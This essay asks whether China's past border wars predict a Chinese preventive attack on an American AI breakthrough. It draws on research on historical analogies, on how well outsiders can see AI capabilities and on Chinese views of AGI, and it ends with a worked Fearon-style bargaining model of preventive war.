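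### Why some wars come to mind first

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that people rely too much on events they lived through themselves, especially early in their careers, and on events that had large consequences for their own country. They rely on these events even more if they know few others. According to the summary of Jervis in Mumford's *Parallels, prescience and the past* (2015), he also found that politicians and soldiers tend to draw lessons from the last war they fought. None of this makes the remembered event a good match for the next one. Jervis adds that people pay more attention to what happened than to why, so they often repeat a successful policy in conditions where it can't work.

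British policy in the Suez crisis of 1956 fits Jervis's description. Anthony Eden, the prime minister, had been foreign secretary when Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland in 1936. When Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, seized the Suez Canal, Eden wrote to President Dwight Eisenhower that the seizure was the opening move in a plan to drive Western influence out of the Arab countries. He compared it to Hitler's early moves and warned against waiting until Nasser's intentions were plain. Eisenhower was not persuaded, and American pressure soon forced Britain to end its attack on Egypt.

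Leaders can also draw different lessons from the same war, so choosing an analogy does not settle what to do. Mumford retells Bob Woodward's account of how the American government planned its response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. President George W. Bush complained that everyone was thinking about the Gulf War of 1991, which he considered the wrong analogy. He thought about Vietnam instead, and concluded that the government must not lose the public's support. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, also thought about Vietnam, but worried about fighting without a coherent plan. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, concluded from the same war that America should not pause its bombing.

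Mumford thinks that since 2001 politicians have used analogies less to make decisions and more to justify policies they favour on ideological grounds. He admits that the practice is old, and cites Eden's letter as an example. Jorden's two papers on Vietnam also look more like justification than the sincere reasoning Khong describes, since Jorden knew the facts that did not fit. The two uses are hard to tell apart, because a leader may come to believe an argument by repeating it. One way to check is to compare what officials said in public with what they said in private, where they had less reason to perform. At a closed White House meeting in July 1965, Ambassador Henry Cabot Lodge answered Ball's case for withdrawal by invoking Munich, the 1938 agreement that let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia.

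The historian Ernest May found in *"Lessons" of the Past* (1973) that American policymakers often relied on what they thought history taught, but ordinarily used history badly. They seized on the first analogy that came to mind, without looking for others or asking how it might mislead them. May thought they could learn to use history better.

The claim that Beijing shoots first has several of the features Jervis warned about. Of China's wars, Americans know best the Korean War, in which Chinese soldiers killed Americans. Far fewer people remember China's boundary treaty with Burma, which is equally part of the record. Chinese leaders will also have their own analogies. In an AI crisis, they might think first of the collapse of the Soviet Union, for example, rather than the wars of 1950 to 1979.

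### What hindsight adds

Knowing how an event ended makes the ending look more predictable than it was, an effect Fischhoff calls "creeping determinism". People exaggerate how far others could have foreseen the outcome, and they even misremember their own forecasts as better than they were. Ball's 1961 warning now looks obviously right because well over 300,000 American troops were in Vietnam by the end of 1966, but it was not obvious to Kennedy, who had other advisers making confident predictions too. In the same way, a reader who knows that China attacked India in October 1962 can easily see that summer as a steady approach to war.

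Hindsight also makes it harder to learn from the past. Fischhoff points out that whenever people explain an event, they test the rules by which they understand the world. If the event seems inevitable, their rules pass the test too easily and they see no reason to change them. An analyst who believes that China fights when its position is worsening can read about each war, find the worsening position, and grow more confident each time without having risked being wrong.

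Historical analogies mislead partly because people look at only some of the cases. To see whether two things go together, one needs to count how often both occurred, how often each occurred without the other, and how often neither did. Fischhoff reports that people attend mostly to the first count, so they notice when rain follows cloud-seeding and forget when it doesn't. For China, the cases that combine a slipping claim with the use of force include 1962 and 1969. The hilltop assaults on Vietnam in the 1980s, which Fravel's theory doesn't explain, may be cases of force without a slipping claim. In 1959, China lost several Paracel Islands to South Vietnam and accepted the decline in its position. Most disputes in most years would involve neither a slipping claim nor force.

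With so few wars, an analyst can also easily find an explanation that fits them all. Statisticians call this overfitting. Fischhoff compares an overfitted theory to a suit cut so closely to one man in one pose that it won't fit anyone else, or even the same man once he breathes out. The four wars share many features besides a worsening position. For example, all began under leaders who had fought in the revolution, and all were fought on land. An analyst could build a rule from any of these features, but the past wars alone would not show which rule will hold next time.

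Telling people about hindsight bias does little to reduce it. Fischhoff reports that making them argue that events could have turned out otherwise works better, though even this does not seem to be enough. He suggests also going back to records from before the outcome. For 1962, an analyst could ask whether China would still have attacked if India had stopped setting up posts in July, or if Chiang Kai-shek had invaded from Taiwan and tied down China's troops on the coast. If either change could plausibly have prevented the attack, a worsening position was not enough by itself to cause it.

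### What experiments have found

The case studies show officials using analogies, but they can't show what those officials would have decided about Vietnam in 1965 without the memory of Korea. Experiments can isolate an analogy's effect by changing only the analogy and keeping everything else the same.

*Seeing the past in the present* (1981), by the psychologist Thomas Gilovich, reports three experiments on how irrelevant similarities affect judgment. In the first two, 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches rated imaginary players, and gave higher ratings to those whose descriptions included an irrelevant comparison with a professional in the same position. In the third, 42 political science students recommended how the United States should respond to an imaginary crisis in which a large country threatened a small one. Some read a version with incidental reminders of the Second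 World War, such as refugees fleeing in boxcars, while others read a version meant to recall Vietnam, in which the refugees fled in small boats. These details had no bearing on what the United States should do, but students who read the Second World War version recommended more forceful intervention. The sample was small, and the students were not responsible for any real decision.

*When History Seems to Repeat Itself* (Ghilani, Luminet and Klein, 2022) tested whether a lesson from history changes people's forecasts of real events. Across four studies, 1,282 participants read a claim about what had caused a past event, then divided 100 percent among three possible outcomes of a current one.

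- In the first study, 132 mostly Belgian psychology students read either that the harsh Versailles Treaty of 1919 had helped cause the Second World War or that the lenient Munich Agreement had. They then read that the United States had been either tough or conciliatory in nuclear talks with Iran. The researchers expected more pessimism when American policy matched the policy that had supposedly failed before. Overall they found no significant effect, but it did appear among students who knew less about current affairs.
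- The second study repeated this with 392 British adults. Again there was no overall effect, and again the influence of the lesson depended on how much people knew. The better-informed leaned slightly the other way.
- In the third study, 361 mostly Belgian and French participants read that American strikes on al-Qaeda in 1998 had either provoked the attacks of 11 September 2001 or prevented a worse one. They then forecast the success of Italy's part in the campaign against the Islamic State.
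- The fourth study told 397 people that an independence referendum had played either a major or a minor part in causing the Kosovo War, and asked them about Catalonia after its referendum of 2017. It found no effect. The researchers call it inconclusive, because both versions blamed the referendum to some degree.

Ghilani and colleagues report a significant effect in the third study, in the direction they predicted. But the unadjusted averages differ in the opposite direction, and the two groups started with nearly equal expectations, so this result warrants caution.

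Across the four studies combined, the effect was d = –0.08, which was not statistically significant. The measure d is the difference between the two groups' average answers divided by the typical spread of individual answers. At 0.08, a randomly chosen person from the group with the matching lesson would be more pessimistic than one from the other group about 52 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. The effect was larger among people who knew less about the current event, at –0.24, or about 57 times in 100, and close to zero among those who knew more. A second calculation, which allowed the true effect to differ between studies, gave a slightly larger figure for the less informed, but its margin of error just included zero.

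An effect this small could still matter in politics. Participants had read one short text, and the first two studies presented the history and the news as separate pieces of research. A government deciding about war may hear the same comparison for months from people it trusts. If its members are closely divided, a small change in their expectations could change the decision. The effect in the third study also didn't depend on whether people found the comparison sound. Planners who would not defend the claim that Beijing shoots first might still think a Chinese attack slightly more likely because they have heard it.

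Everyone also knows little about an AI breakthrough that has not happened, which may make analogies more tempting. This is an extrapolation, because the participants differed in what they knew about events already under way.

The experiments cannot show how officials decide about war. Most participants were students or people recruited online, and they made forecasts without advisers or secret intelligence. Officials usually know much more about current events, which might protect them from misleading analogies, but the officials Khong studied were also well informed and still relied on the Korea analogy. Ghilani and colleagues suggest that people who know very little and people who know a great deal might both rely on analogies, though they looked for this pattern and did not find it.

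### Why nobody can do without precedents

Despite these errors, a government facing a new event has only the past to reason from. Jeffrey Record, who studied how the Munich and Vietnam analogies affected American policy, treats reasoning by analogy as normal but warns against relying on it too much. Fischhoff also accepts that people are largely justified in depending on the past, and asks where else they could turn for experience. Mumford notes that Jervis called analogies a "shortcut to rationality". They give a leader a starting point when working everything out afresh would take too long.

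General theories have the same problem, because scholars tested them on past cases too. An analyst who rejects China's border wars in favor of a theory of preventive war still relies on the cases of Japan in 1941 and Germany in 1914. People who drop one analogy often adopt another, as Bush did when he replaced the Gulf War analogy with Vietnam. One way to use precedents well is to compare several systematically.

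In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Ernest May and the political scientist Richard Neustadt proposed a simple routine for officials. Before considering an analogy, officials should sort what they believe about the present situation into what is known, what is unclear and what they merely presume. Then they should list how each analogy that comes to mind resembles the present and how it differs. Sorting first matters because officials can otherwise fill gaps in their knowledge from the analogy without noticing. In 1965, for instance, officials who thought of Korea could easily presume that the enemy came mainly from outside South Vietnam.

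China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and American AI laboratories depend on chips from Taiwan. It is unclear how long an American lead would last after a breakthrough. Analysts who predict a Chinese attack presume that Chinese leaders would see the lead as a threat to their survival and would consider force useful. The prediction depends mostly on these presumptions, and the border wars make them seem better supported than they are.

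In October 1964, Ball had listed differences between Korea and Vietnam. In Korea, he wrote, the United States had a United Nations mandate, the government in the South was stable, and the war had begun with an open invasion by about 100,000 troops. His colleagues could have listed just as many similarities, including a divided country, a communist North with Soviet and Chinese support, and an American ally in the South. The two lists would not have shown which similarities or differences mattered.

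### The test of a causal likeness

Separating surface similarities from causal ones helps in choosing among the entries. A surface similarity is any feature that two cases share, while a causal similarity is a shared feature that helped produce the outcome in the earlier case. Only causal similarities give a reason to expect the same outcome again, so only they will count in comparing China's wars with an AI contest. Likewise, the absence of mountains from the AI race is a relevant difference only if mountains helped cause the 1962 war.

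An analyst can test an analogy by asking whether a feature of the past case made its outcome more likely, and whether the present case shares that feature. American troops could save South Korea partly because they faced regular armies along a front. In Vietnam they mostly did not, so the Korean War gave little reason to expect success there. China attacked in 1950 partly because American troops were approaching its border through an ally's territory. An invasion of North Vietnam would have recreated that danger, so the Korean War did give good reason to worry that China would intervene again.

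Some similarities between the border wars and an AI contest are of little use for predicting how China would respond. The Communist Party governed China during all four wars and still does, but Party rule cannot by itself explain why China fought, because the Party also governed during the seventeen disputes in which Fravel found that China made concessions. It also means little that China's rival is again a powerful foreign state, because China compromised with powerful states as well as weak ones.

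The more serious candidates for the cause depend on which explanation of the wars is right. In Fravel's theory, the cause is a worsening position that China has the military means to reverse, and in Godwin and Miller's, it is a Chinese warning that the rival has ignored. The test cannot settle disputes among historians, but it does show what would have to be true of the AI case for each explanation to apply. People can also invent causes after the fact, and Ghilani and colleagues gave some of their participants made-up causal claims. A proposed cause is more believable when it was missing or weaker in similar cases where China did not fight.

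The contrast between 1962 and 1986 meets that standard fairly well, because Indian troops moved forward in both years but China went to war only in 1962, when it was losing ground along much of the border. Chinese soldiers could see the Indian posts going up in both years, so Beijing could judge how much ground it was losing. An AI breakthrough could have a similar effect only if Beijing knew or believed it was happening.

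## Could Beijing see an AI breakthrough as it saw troops near a border?

When Indian soldiers set up a post on a disputed Himalayan ridge in 1962, Chinese soldiers could mark it on a map, estimate how many men it held, and report that India now occupied ground it had not occupied the week before. In Fravel's terms, each new post therefore slightly reduced China's bargaining power. Beijing could see this loss without working out what the post might lead to.

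An AI project gives a foreign government much less evidence than troops near a border do. To tell that an American breakthrough had weakened China, Beijing would have to know what went into the project, how capable the resulting model was, and how that capability would change the balance of power. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* says that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles".

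| What Beijing would need to see | Himalayan border, 1962 | American AI project |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Soldiers, roads and supplies, which patrols could count | Chips, electricity and buildings, partly visible from space |
| Capability | Whether the troops could hold the ridge, which officers could judge from experience | What the best model can do, which outsiders can test only after its release |
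| Effect on the balance of power | India held more of the disputed land | Uncertain, perhaps even to the developer |

### Counting chips and buildings

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* shows how much an outsider can learn about the inputs. Epoch AI, a research group, used satellite images to follow the construction of a data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, where the Chinese company Huawei runs its own AI chips. In March 2026 one new building had cooling towers, but there was no water vapour above them and a crane still stood over the roof, so Epoch AI judged that the building was not yet running at full capacity. By May, cars were parked outside and coloured smears in the images showed that the cooling fans were turning, so Epoch AI counted the building as operational. It added another building in August.

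Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the Horinger site had 170 megawatts of power for computing and the capacity of 81,000 H100s, a chip made by the American company Nvidia. It based the estimate on the site's cooling equipment, company disclosures and the efficiency of Huawei's chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that analysts convert other chips to H100s by dividing their peak number of operations per second by the H100's. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Horinger's capacity at 7 percent of that of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. If a research group can estimate a Chinese site's capacity this way, Chinese intelligence can presumably do at least as well for a site in Tennessee.

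The estimate still involves some guesswork. Epoch AI assumes that about 76 percent of the server racks at Horinger are in use, the reported rate for the surrounding district. If all were in use, the site's capacity would be almost a third higher. Totals for a whole country can be much less certain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Its middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power.

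Even an exact count of chips would not show what they were being used for. ChinaTalk argues that the US government can't know how China uses its computing power without something like a rule requiring sellers to identify their customers. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives an example of how American officials could misread a buildup. They might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was racing ahead in AI, when it was preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. Beijing could make the same mistake about a new American data centre.

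Nuclear programmes are easier to observe than AI because they need special facilities. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe note that inspectors can visit a nuclear power plant without learning much about a country's conventional forces. They argue that civilian and military AI look nearly identical, so inspectors would need access to algorithms and data that governments and companies want to keep secret.

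### Judging what a model can do

Outsiders can test a model once its developer has released it. But the leading laboratories hold stronger models than the ones they release, so a government that tests only public models learns only the minimum a rival can do. Governments may also be slow to assess public models. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the US Department of Commerce had published only three assessments of Chinese models, with delays of weeks or months after the technical analysis was complete. Officials may therefore have known more than they published.

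In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that shocked investors. Senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations and many leading American developers said it had surprised them. According to AI Frontiers, DeepSeek built R1 with considerably less money and much less infrastructure than American companies needed for their leading models. DeepSeek's developers partly credited better algorithms, which do not show up in satellite images.

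R1 narrowed the American lead in AI but did not put China ahead, so we can learn little from the episode about how a government would react to falling far behind. But it shows that a government with large intelligence agencies can overlook an advance by a company that publishes its models for anyone to download. Beijing could also overlook an advance in California, especially if the company kept its best model to itself.

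Beijing might learn of a breakthrough through spies. Delaney expects China to follow American AI closely, because American laboratories probably lack the security to prevent it. AI Frontiers also judged in 2025 that Chinese intelligence had an easier task than its American counterpart, because security was lax even at the largest American laboratories, while the Chinese state could watch its own companies and citizens with few restrictions. However, Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that language models will lead to superintelligence. Chinese officials might therefore not believe an accurate report about an American model.

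Watching an Indian border post gave Chinese soldiers only information about it, but a spy with enough access to an American laboratory to measure its best model might also be able to copy the model's weights. Deeper access would therefore improve both Beijing's view of a breakthrough and its chance of sharing in it.

American companies might also announce a breakthrough themselves. Vaynman and Volpe expect advances towards AGI to be fairly visible to other governments, because private companies lead the field and have strong economic reasons to publicise their work. Advances would be less visible if Washington moved the work into a secret state project. Companies also have reasons to exaggerate, so Beijing might be alarmed by a lead that was mostly hype.

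### Judging what it would change

Even if the Chinese government obtained an American laboratory's test results, it would still have to decide what they meant for China's power. Delaney thinks predicting the effects of an unprecedented technology is far harder than tracking its development by spying. Governments might also draw different conclusions from the same facts. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that two states might go to war because each thought it had a good chance of winning.

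Some effects of a breakthrough would become visible over time. James Fearon, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues' collection, gives the example of an AGI with brilliant ideas for a drone swarm. Someone would still have to build factories, set up production and make thousands of decisions about how the armed forces would use the drones. Foreign governments could watch at least some of this, as they could a rival building a road to the frontier.

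Vaynman and Volpe expect less warning than Fearon does. They write that AI might let armed forces convert civilian systems to military use in hours rather than months, because it depends more on software and data than on specialised hardware. Fearon's argument applies best to weapons that nobody has built yet, while Vaynman and Volpe's applies best to cyberattacks and equipment already in service. Beijing would therefore probably get better warning of a new American drone fleet than of a new way to break into its networks.

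### No line on the map

In October 1950 Zhou Enlai could tell the Americans to stop at the 38th parallel. It is hard to think of an equivalent line for AI. CNAS divides the contest into four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp of it, only one has it, and both have it. It warns that the phases might blur together, because AGI's emergence may be neither discrete nor observable. Either problem could arise without the other. A laboratory could make a sudden leap in secret, or its models could improve in public but so gradually that nobody could say when they had become AGI.

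*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes deterrence by sabotage, which it calls mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr objected that there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. Partly for that reason, they argued, intelligence about a rival's AI would hardly be reliable enough to justify starting a war, as Mazarr restates in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They also feared that each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". The lack of a clear threshold thus also makes a mistaken attack more likely.

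Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, which works partly because a nuclear attack is a clear red line and the other side can see the missiles coming. A launch is not gradual, so a government does not have to judge whether one has begun.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend MAIM but accept that "AGI" is too vague a threshold for a threat of sabotage. They propose a narrower one, the point at which a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation of AI without human help. They cite projections that getting from there to superintelligence would take months to years, which would give a rival time to respond.

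Automated AI research is a clearer threshold than "AGI", but outsiders would still struggle to tell when a laboratory had crossed it. Delaney calls it a fuzzy and continuous line. AI coding agents are already crucial to developing new AI, so laboratories may replace their human researchers one task at a time. A data centre running AI researchers would look much the same from above as one running customer-service chatbots. Delaney adds that the United States could expand its computing power and training runs in small steps, so that no single step gave China a reason to intervene.

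Delaney nevertheless thinks that vague red lines can deter. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian jet or drone would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia would probably be more aggressive if it knew that no NATO country would shoot. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly note that American generals have indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. The generals have not said how destructive the attack would have to be, and rivals seem unwilling to test the threshold.

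In both examples, though, only the response is uncertain. NATO can follow a Russian jet on radar, and Americans would notice if their power grid failed, but Beijing might not know whether an AI breakthrough had happened. The examples show that China could make Washington more cautious without saying exactly what it would punish, but not how China would know when to act.

Delaney also suggests that China could signal its limits by escalating gradually. It would probably begin with cyberattacks and small acts of sabotage, which would leave time to negotiate. This resembles the stepwise warnings China gave before most of its wars, but it works only if Washington recognises the sabotage as Chinese and understands which activity provoked it.

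### Do Chinese leaders see AGI as a threat?

Beijing could see Indian posts as a threat without predicting the future, but a US lead in AI would alarm Chinese leaders only if they believed it could give the United States power over China. Hendrycks and Khoja assume that Chinese security analysts are as alert to this possibility as American ones, but the public evidence for that is mixed.

Chinese policy has mostly promoted the use of AI in the economy. The government's AI Plus plan of August 2025 set adoption targets of 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, and did not make AGI its goal. According to Remler, China's latest five-year plan lists AI first among "frontier technologies", ahead of quantum computing and fusion. That shows only that AI matters to Beijing. Kyle Chan of RAND found in February 2026 that Chinese policy documents rarely mentioned AGI. Xi Jinping, China's leader,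 did not use the term at a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025.

The meaning of a key phrase in these documents is disputed. *Tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean either "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) or "general-purpose AI". The first suggests a machine that matches people across most kinds of thinking, while the second could describe a system that already helps with many everyday tasks. In October 2025 Matthew Johnson, writing for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, argued that AGI had quietly become central to Beijing's strategy. Much of his evidence was policy documents that used the phrase, but many of those passages make more sense if it means general-purpose AI. The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who drew attention to the ambiguity, concluded that American-linked actors had almost entirely constructed the story of a Chinese race to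 superintelligence, though he acknowledged that he could not see into China's defence sector.

A January 2025 article in *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of China's armed forces, partly fills that gap. In it, Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng of China's National Defense University discussed how AGI might change war. Hu had held the rank of major general and designed the armed forces' first large-scale computer war-gaming system. Rong and Hu spell out the Chinese phrase once and then use the English letters "AGI", so the translation problem does not arise.

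Rong and Hu reject the view that AGI would merely improve existing weapons. They warn that it could favour attackers so strongly that striking first would become the best defence. They end by urging readers to consider how to guard against an enemy's surprise attack with AGI. This resembles the reasoning that the border-war analogy attributes to Beijing, but they are describing a first strike between armies equipped with AGI. They do not propose attacking a foreign laboratory to stop it from building AGI. They also caution that armed forces with no practical experience of AGI could easily overestimate an enemy's capabilities.

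The article shows that people who train senior Chinese officers were thinking about AGI as a strategic danger by early 2025. But an article in an official newspaper is not government policy, even though editors check that it fits the Party's positions. Over the next year or so, Chinese military writing turned to more practical matters, such as buying AI systems and connecting them to sensors and command networks, and the article had no obvious sequel.

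More recent assessments also suggest that Beijing is interested but not panicking. Mazarr wrote in 2026 that, according to most reports, Chinese experts did not think China was approaching a profound strategic disadvantage. In August 2026 CNAS found that AGI was becoming a higher priority for Beijing but did not guide AI work in China as it did in Silicon Valley. By then the American and Chinese leaders had discussed AI in person and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. Chinese views could change within months if American models began to do things that Chinese ones could not. For now, anyone who predicts a Chinese attack has to assume that Chinese leaders have a fear of AGI they have not expressed in public.

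### How well did Beijing see its borders?

The contrast with the border wars is real but easy to exaggerate, because Beijing could see its rivals' soldiers much better than their intentions. In 1950 it knew that American forces were advancing through North Korea, but it had to guess whether they would stop at the Chinese border, and feared that they would not. Before the clash of 1969, China could count the Soviet divisions arriving in the region, but it could not tell from the number alone whether Moscow meant to attack or only to intimidate. In both cases China judged that its position was getting worse partly because it feared what would come next.

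China's opponents also misread what they saw and heard. Zhou's warning about the 38th parallel reached Washington through the Indian ambassador in Beijing, and American officials understood it to exempt South Korean troops. Even a warning about a specific line on a map could be misunderstood. India kept setting up posts in 1962 although China had warned it to stop.

In an AI contest, Beijing would have to guess at American intentions too, and it would be less sure of American capabilities. Analysts disagree about whether this would make an attack less likely. Vaynman and Volpe think uncertainty about the size and durability of a lead reduces the incentive for dramatic action, while Hendrycks and Khoja think poor visibility could drive states to escalate early or by mistake.

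The disagreement depends on how much Chinese leaders think they could lose. Suppose they believed that American domination would be twenty times as bad for China as the war an attack would start, and that attacking would certainly prevent that domination. By simple arithmetic, an attack would be worthwhile if they saw a 5 percent chance that the Americans were about to gain a decisive advantage. If the attack had only a 50 percent chance of working, the threshold would be 10 percent. Poor intelligence makes it hard to rule out chances that small. Few governments would start a war on such a calculation, and China's past wars offer no example. Before each of them, Beijing had months or years of visible evidence, such as advancing armies, new posts, extra divisions or an invasion of an ally.

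Poor visibility would also make a crisis harder to end. In June 1962, when the United States told China that it would not support an invasion from Taiwan, Beijing could watch the coast to see whether an invasion came. If Washington promised to stop an AI project, China could not easily check that it had. The data centers would still be there, and if their cooling fans kept running, the chips inside might be training a superintelligence or just answering customers' questions.

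## Would there be the same pressure to act before it was too late?

In the summer of 1962 India kept adding posts on disputed land and showed no sign of stopping, so Chinese leaders had reason to think any later settlement would be worse for them. An AI breakthrough would put similar pressure on Beijing if it gave the United States a lot more power, did so quickly, and left China no way to catch up. If any of these conditions were missing, Beijing could more safely wait.

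### Why a rising state's promises don't help

War harms both sides, so there is almost always some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon gives two main reasons why rational governments may fail to reach one. Governments hide their real strength and resolve, because bluffing can win them better terms. They also face commitment problems, which arise when a government cannot bind itself to a bargain it will later want to break.

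Fearon explains preventive war as a commitment problem. A state that is about to grow stronger would like to promise its rival that it won't use its new strength to demand more. But no court or police force can hold it to that promise, and once it is stronger it will gain by demanding more. The rival can foresee this, so it may attack while its chances are still good, even though both governments know a lasting compromise would be better for them.

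Neither side has to be aggressive for this to happen. Fearon assumes that the two governments understand each other's motives perfectly and that both would like to avoid the harm a war would do. The declining state may go to war even if it doesn't expect an attack, because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later. In Fearon's example, the war over Kuwait, Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but if it had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would have had great bargaining power over a country that relied on oil. Chinese leaders could likewise fear an American breakthrough without expecting an invasion, if they thought Washington would later dictate terms over Taiwan or trade.

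German leaders had a similar fear in 1914. Russia's military power was growing, and they expected it to pursue a bolder policy in the Balkans that could destabilise their ally Austria-Hungary. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint to avoid an attack, but Fearon thinks the promise would have been so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. This problem made German leaders more willing to risk a war, but he doesn't think it caused the First World War by itself, since they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

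Powell (2006) argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* that the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power, can lead to preventive wars, preemptive attacks and conflicts over things that affect future bargaining power.

### A worked example

A simplified version of Fearon's model shows how the size, speed and duration of a shift affect the decision. Suppose China and the United States share a benefit worth 1 a year, such as influence over trade and security in Asia. Both value next year's benefit at 0.9 of this year's (δ = 0.9), so holding all of it for ever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. China would win a war today with probability p = 0.5. The winner would take the whole benefit permanently, and the war would cost each side c = 2. Fighting now is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3 to China.

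A permanent equal split would be worth 5 to each side, so both would prefer it to war. But suppose an American breakthrough will cut China's chance of winning by Δ = 0.3, to 0.2, from next year. War would then be worth 0.2 × 10 − 2 = 0 to China, the same as accepting nothing. Washington would have no reason to keep offering half, and both governments know this today.

The most Washington can do to buy China's patience is to concede the whole benefit this year. If it later concedes only what China could win by war, waiting is worth

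1 + δ × max(0, (p − Δ)/(1 − δ) − c) = 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1.

The "max" is there because China can always accept getting nothing rather than fight a war that would leave it worse off. Fighting is worth 3 and waiting only 1, so China does better by attacking. A much smaller shift would also be enough, since with these numbers attacking is better whenever China's chance of winning is certain to fall permanently by more than about 8 percentage points.

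Beijing would probably not be certain, however. Suppose it sees only a 15 percent chance that the shift is real and lasting, and an 85 percent chance that nothing will change. Waiting is then worth 1 + 0.9 × (0.85 × 3 + 0.15 × 0), or about 3.3, and attacking is no longer the better choice. It becomes the better choice only when the chance of a real and lasting shift is above about 26 percent.

The table compares this case with others. Fighting now is worth 3 in all of them, and the value of waiting assumes that Washington concedes everything this year.

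| China's chance of winning a war | Value of waiting | Does attack pay? | Smallest US concession this year that would prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 50 percent | 3.70 | No | 0.30 |
| Falls to 20 percent next year, for good | 1.00 | Yes | 3.00, more than there is to give |
| Has a 15 percent chance of that fall | 3.30 | No | 0.71 |
| Falls by 6 points a year for five years | 3.16 | No | 0.84 |
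| Falls to 20 percent for one year, then recovers | 3.43 | No | 0.57 |
| Falls to 20 percent for three years, then recovers | 2.97 | Yes, barely | 1.03, slightly more than there is to give |

In the last two rows, the United States takes the whole benefit while it is ahead but does not start a war. A slow or short decline makes waiting more attractive, but the choice also depends on what the stronger side concedes in the meantime. If Washington conceded only half of this year's benefit, attacking would be better than waiting in every row except the first, and the break-even chance would drop from 26 percent to about 7 percent. India's posts in 1962 also changed the balance step by step, but India was offering China nothing to make waiting worthwhile.

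Beijing could also wait too long. While evidence of a breakthrough accumulated, the breakthrough might already be reducing China's chance of winning. In the example, attacking is no longer worthwhile once that chance has dropped to 30 percent, even if China is certain that it will drop further. Chinese leaders would therefore have to be fairly confident that they were losing ground while they were still strong enough to act, which is difficult when outsiders can see so little of what a laboratory has achieved.

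### What the example assumes

The most important assumption is that the winner of a war keeps everything and the loser never recovers. None of China's four wars was that decisive.

An attack on AI projects might only delay them. Suppose the two states would split the benefit equally until the breakthrough, and China would get nothing afterwards. If China lost 2 by attacking, the attack would have to delay the breakthrough by six years to be worthwhile. If it lost only 0.5 through sabotage, a two-year delay would be enough, so a government that would never start a war over AI might still be tempted by sabotage.

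The example also treats getting nothing as the worst outcome. If Chinese leaders thought American domination would end their rule, they might value domination at −5, say, and expect later resistance to be hopeless. The break-even chance would then fall from 26 percent to about 10 percent, even if Washington conceded everything this year. A higher cost of war would raise the break-even chance, and above a cost of 4, attacking would not be worthwhile even if the decline were certain. The example's figure of 2 does not account for nuclear escalation.

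Finally, the breakthrough in the example just happens, whereas real governments can respond to threats before their power grows. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes an argument by the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro about military investments that take time to increase a state's power. A rival that could see such an investment clearly could deter it by threatening war before it took effect. Preventive war therefore requires some uncertainty about whether power is about to shift.

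This argument applies only partly to AI. China can see American data centres going up, but companies build them mainly for profit, and nobody knows which one will produce a breakthrough. Beijing could hardly threaten war over every data centre, so it might not make a credible threat until the dangerous work was well under way.

### When preventive war is most likely

Burdette and Demelash apply this kind of reasoning to AGI. Clark, in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter on AI research, quotes the four variables they use to judge the risk of a preventive attack:

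- The expected shift in power. In the example, this is how far China's chance of winning falls, how soon and for how long.
- How well the available means of prevention would work. The example assumes that war has a 50 percent chance of solving China's problem for good.
- What those means would cost, which is c in the example.
- Whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable. This includes the possibility that the rival will make excessive demands once it is stronger, which the example takes for granted.

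The fourth variable is how Beijing expects Washington to use its lead. A large American lead would be less frightening if Beijing thought Washington would use it mostly to get rich. According to the passages Clark quotes, the danger is greatest when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever gets there first. Such leaders might "roll the iron dice" if they also thought force would work without leading to a general war.

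These conditions would rarely all hold at once, which helps explain why *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, RAND's published version of the study, concludes that war is unlikely. Across its three scenarios, an attack to keep a monopoly on AGI still looks more likely than an attack to prevent one.

The worked example suggests one reason for this asymmetry. Suppose the breakthrough has happened, the United States would now win a war with probability 0.8, and both governments expect China to catch up next year. The United States is now the state whose position is about to worsen. For Washington, fighting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 2 = 6, while waiting is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7. A short lead therefore gives China less reason to attack beforehand but the United States more reason to attack while it is ahead. If Beijing expected Washington to act on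 that incentive, it could no longer count on outlasting the American lead, and waiting would again be worth only 1 for China.

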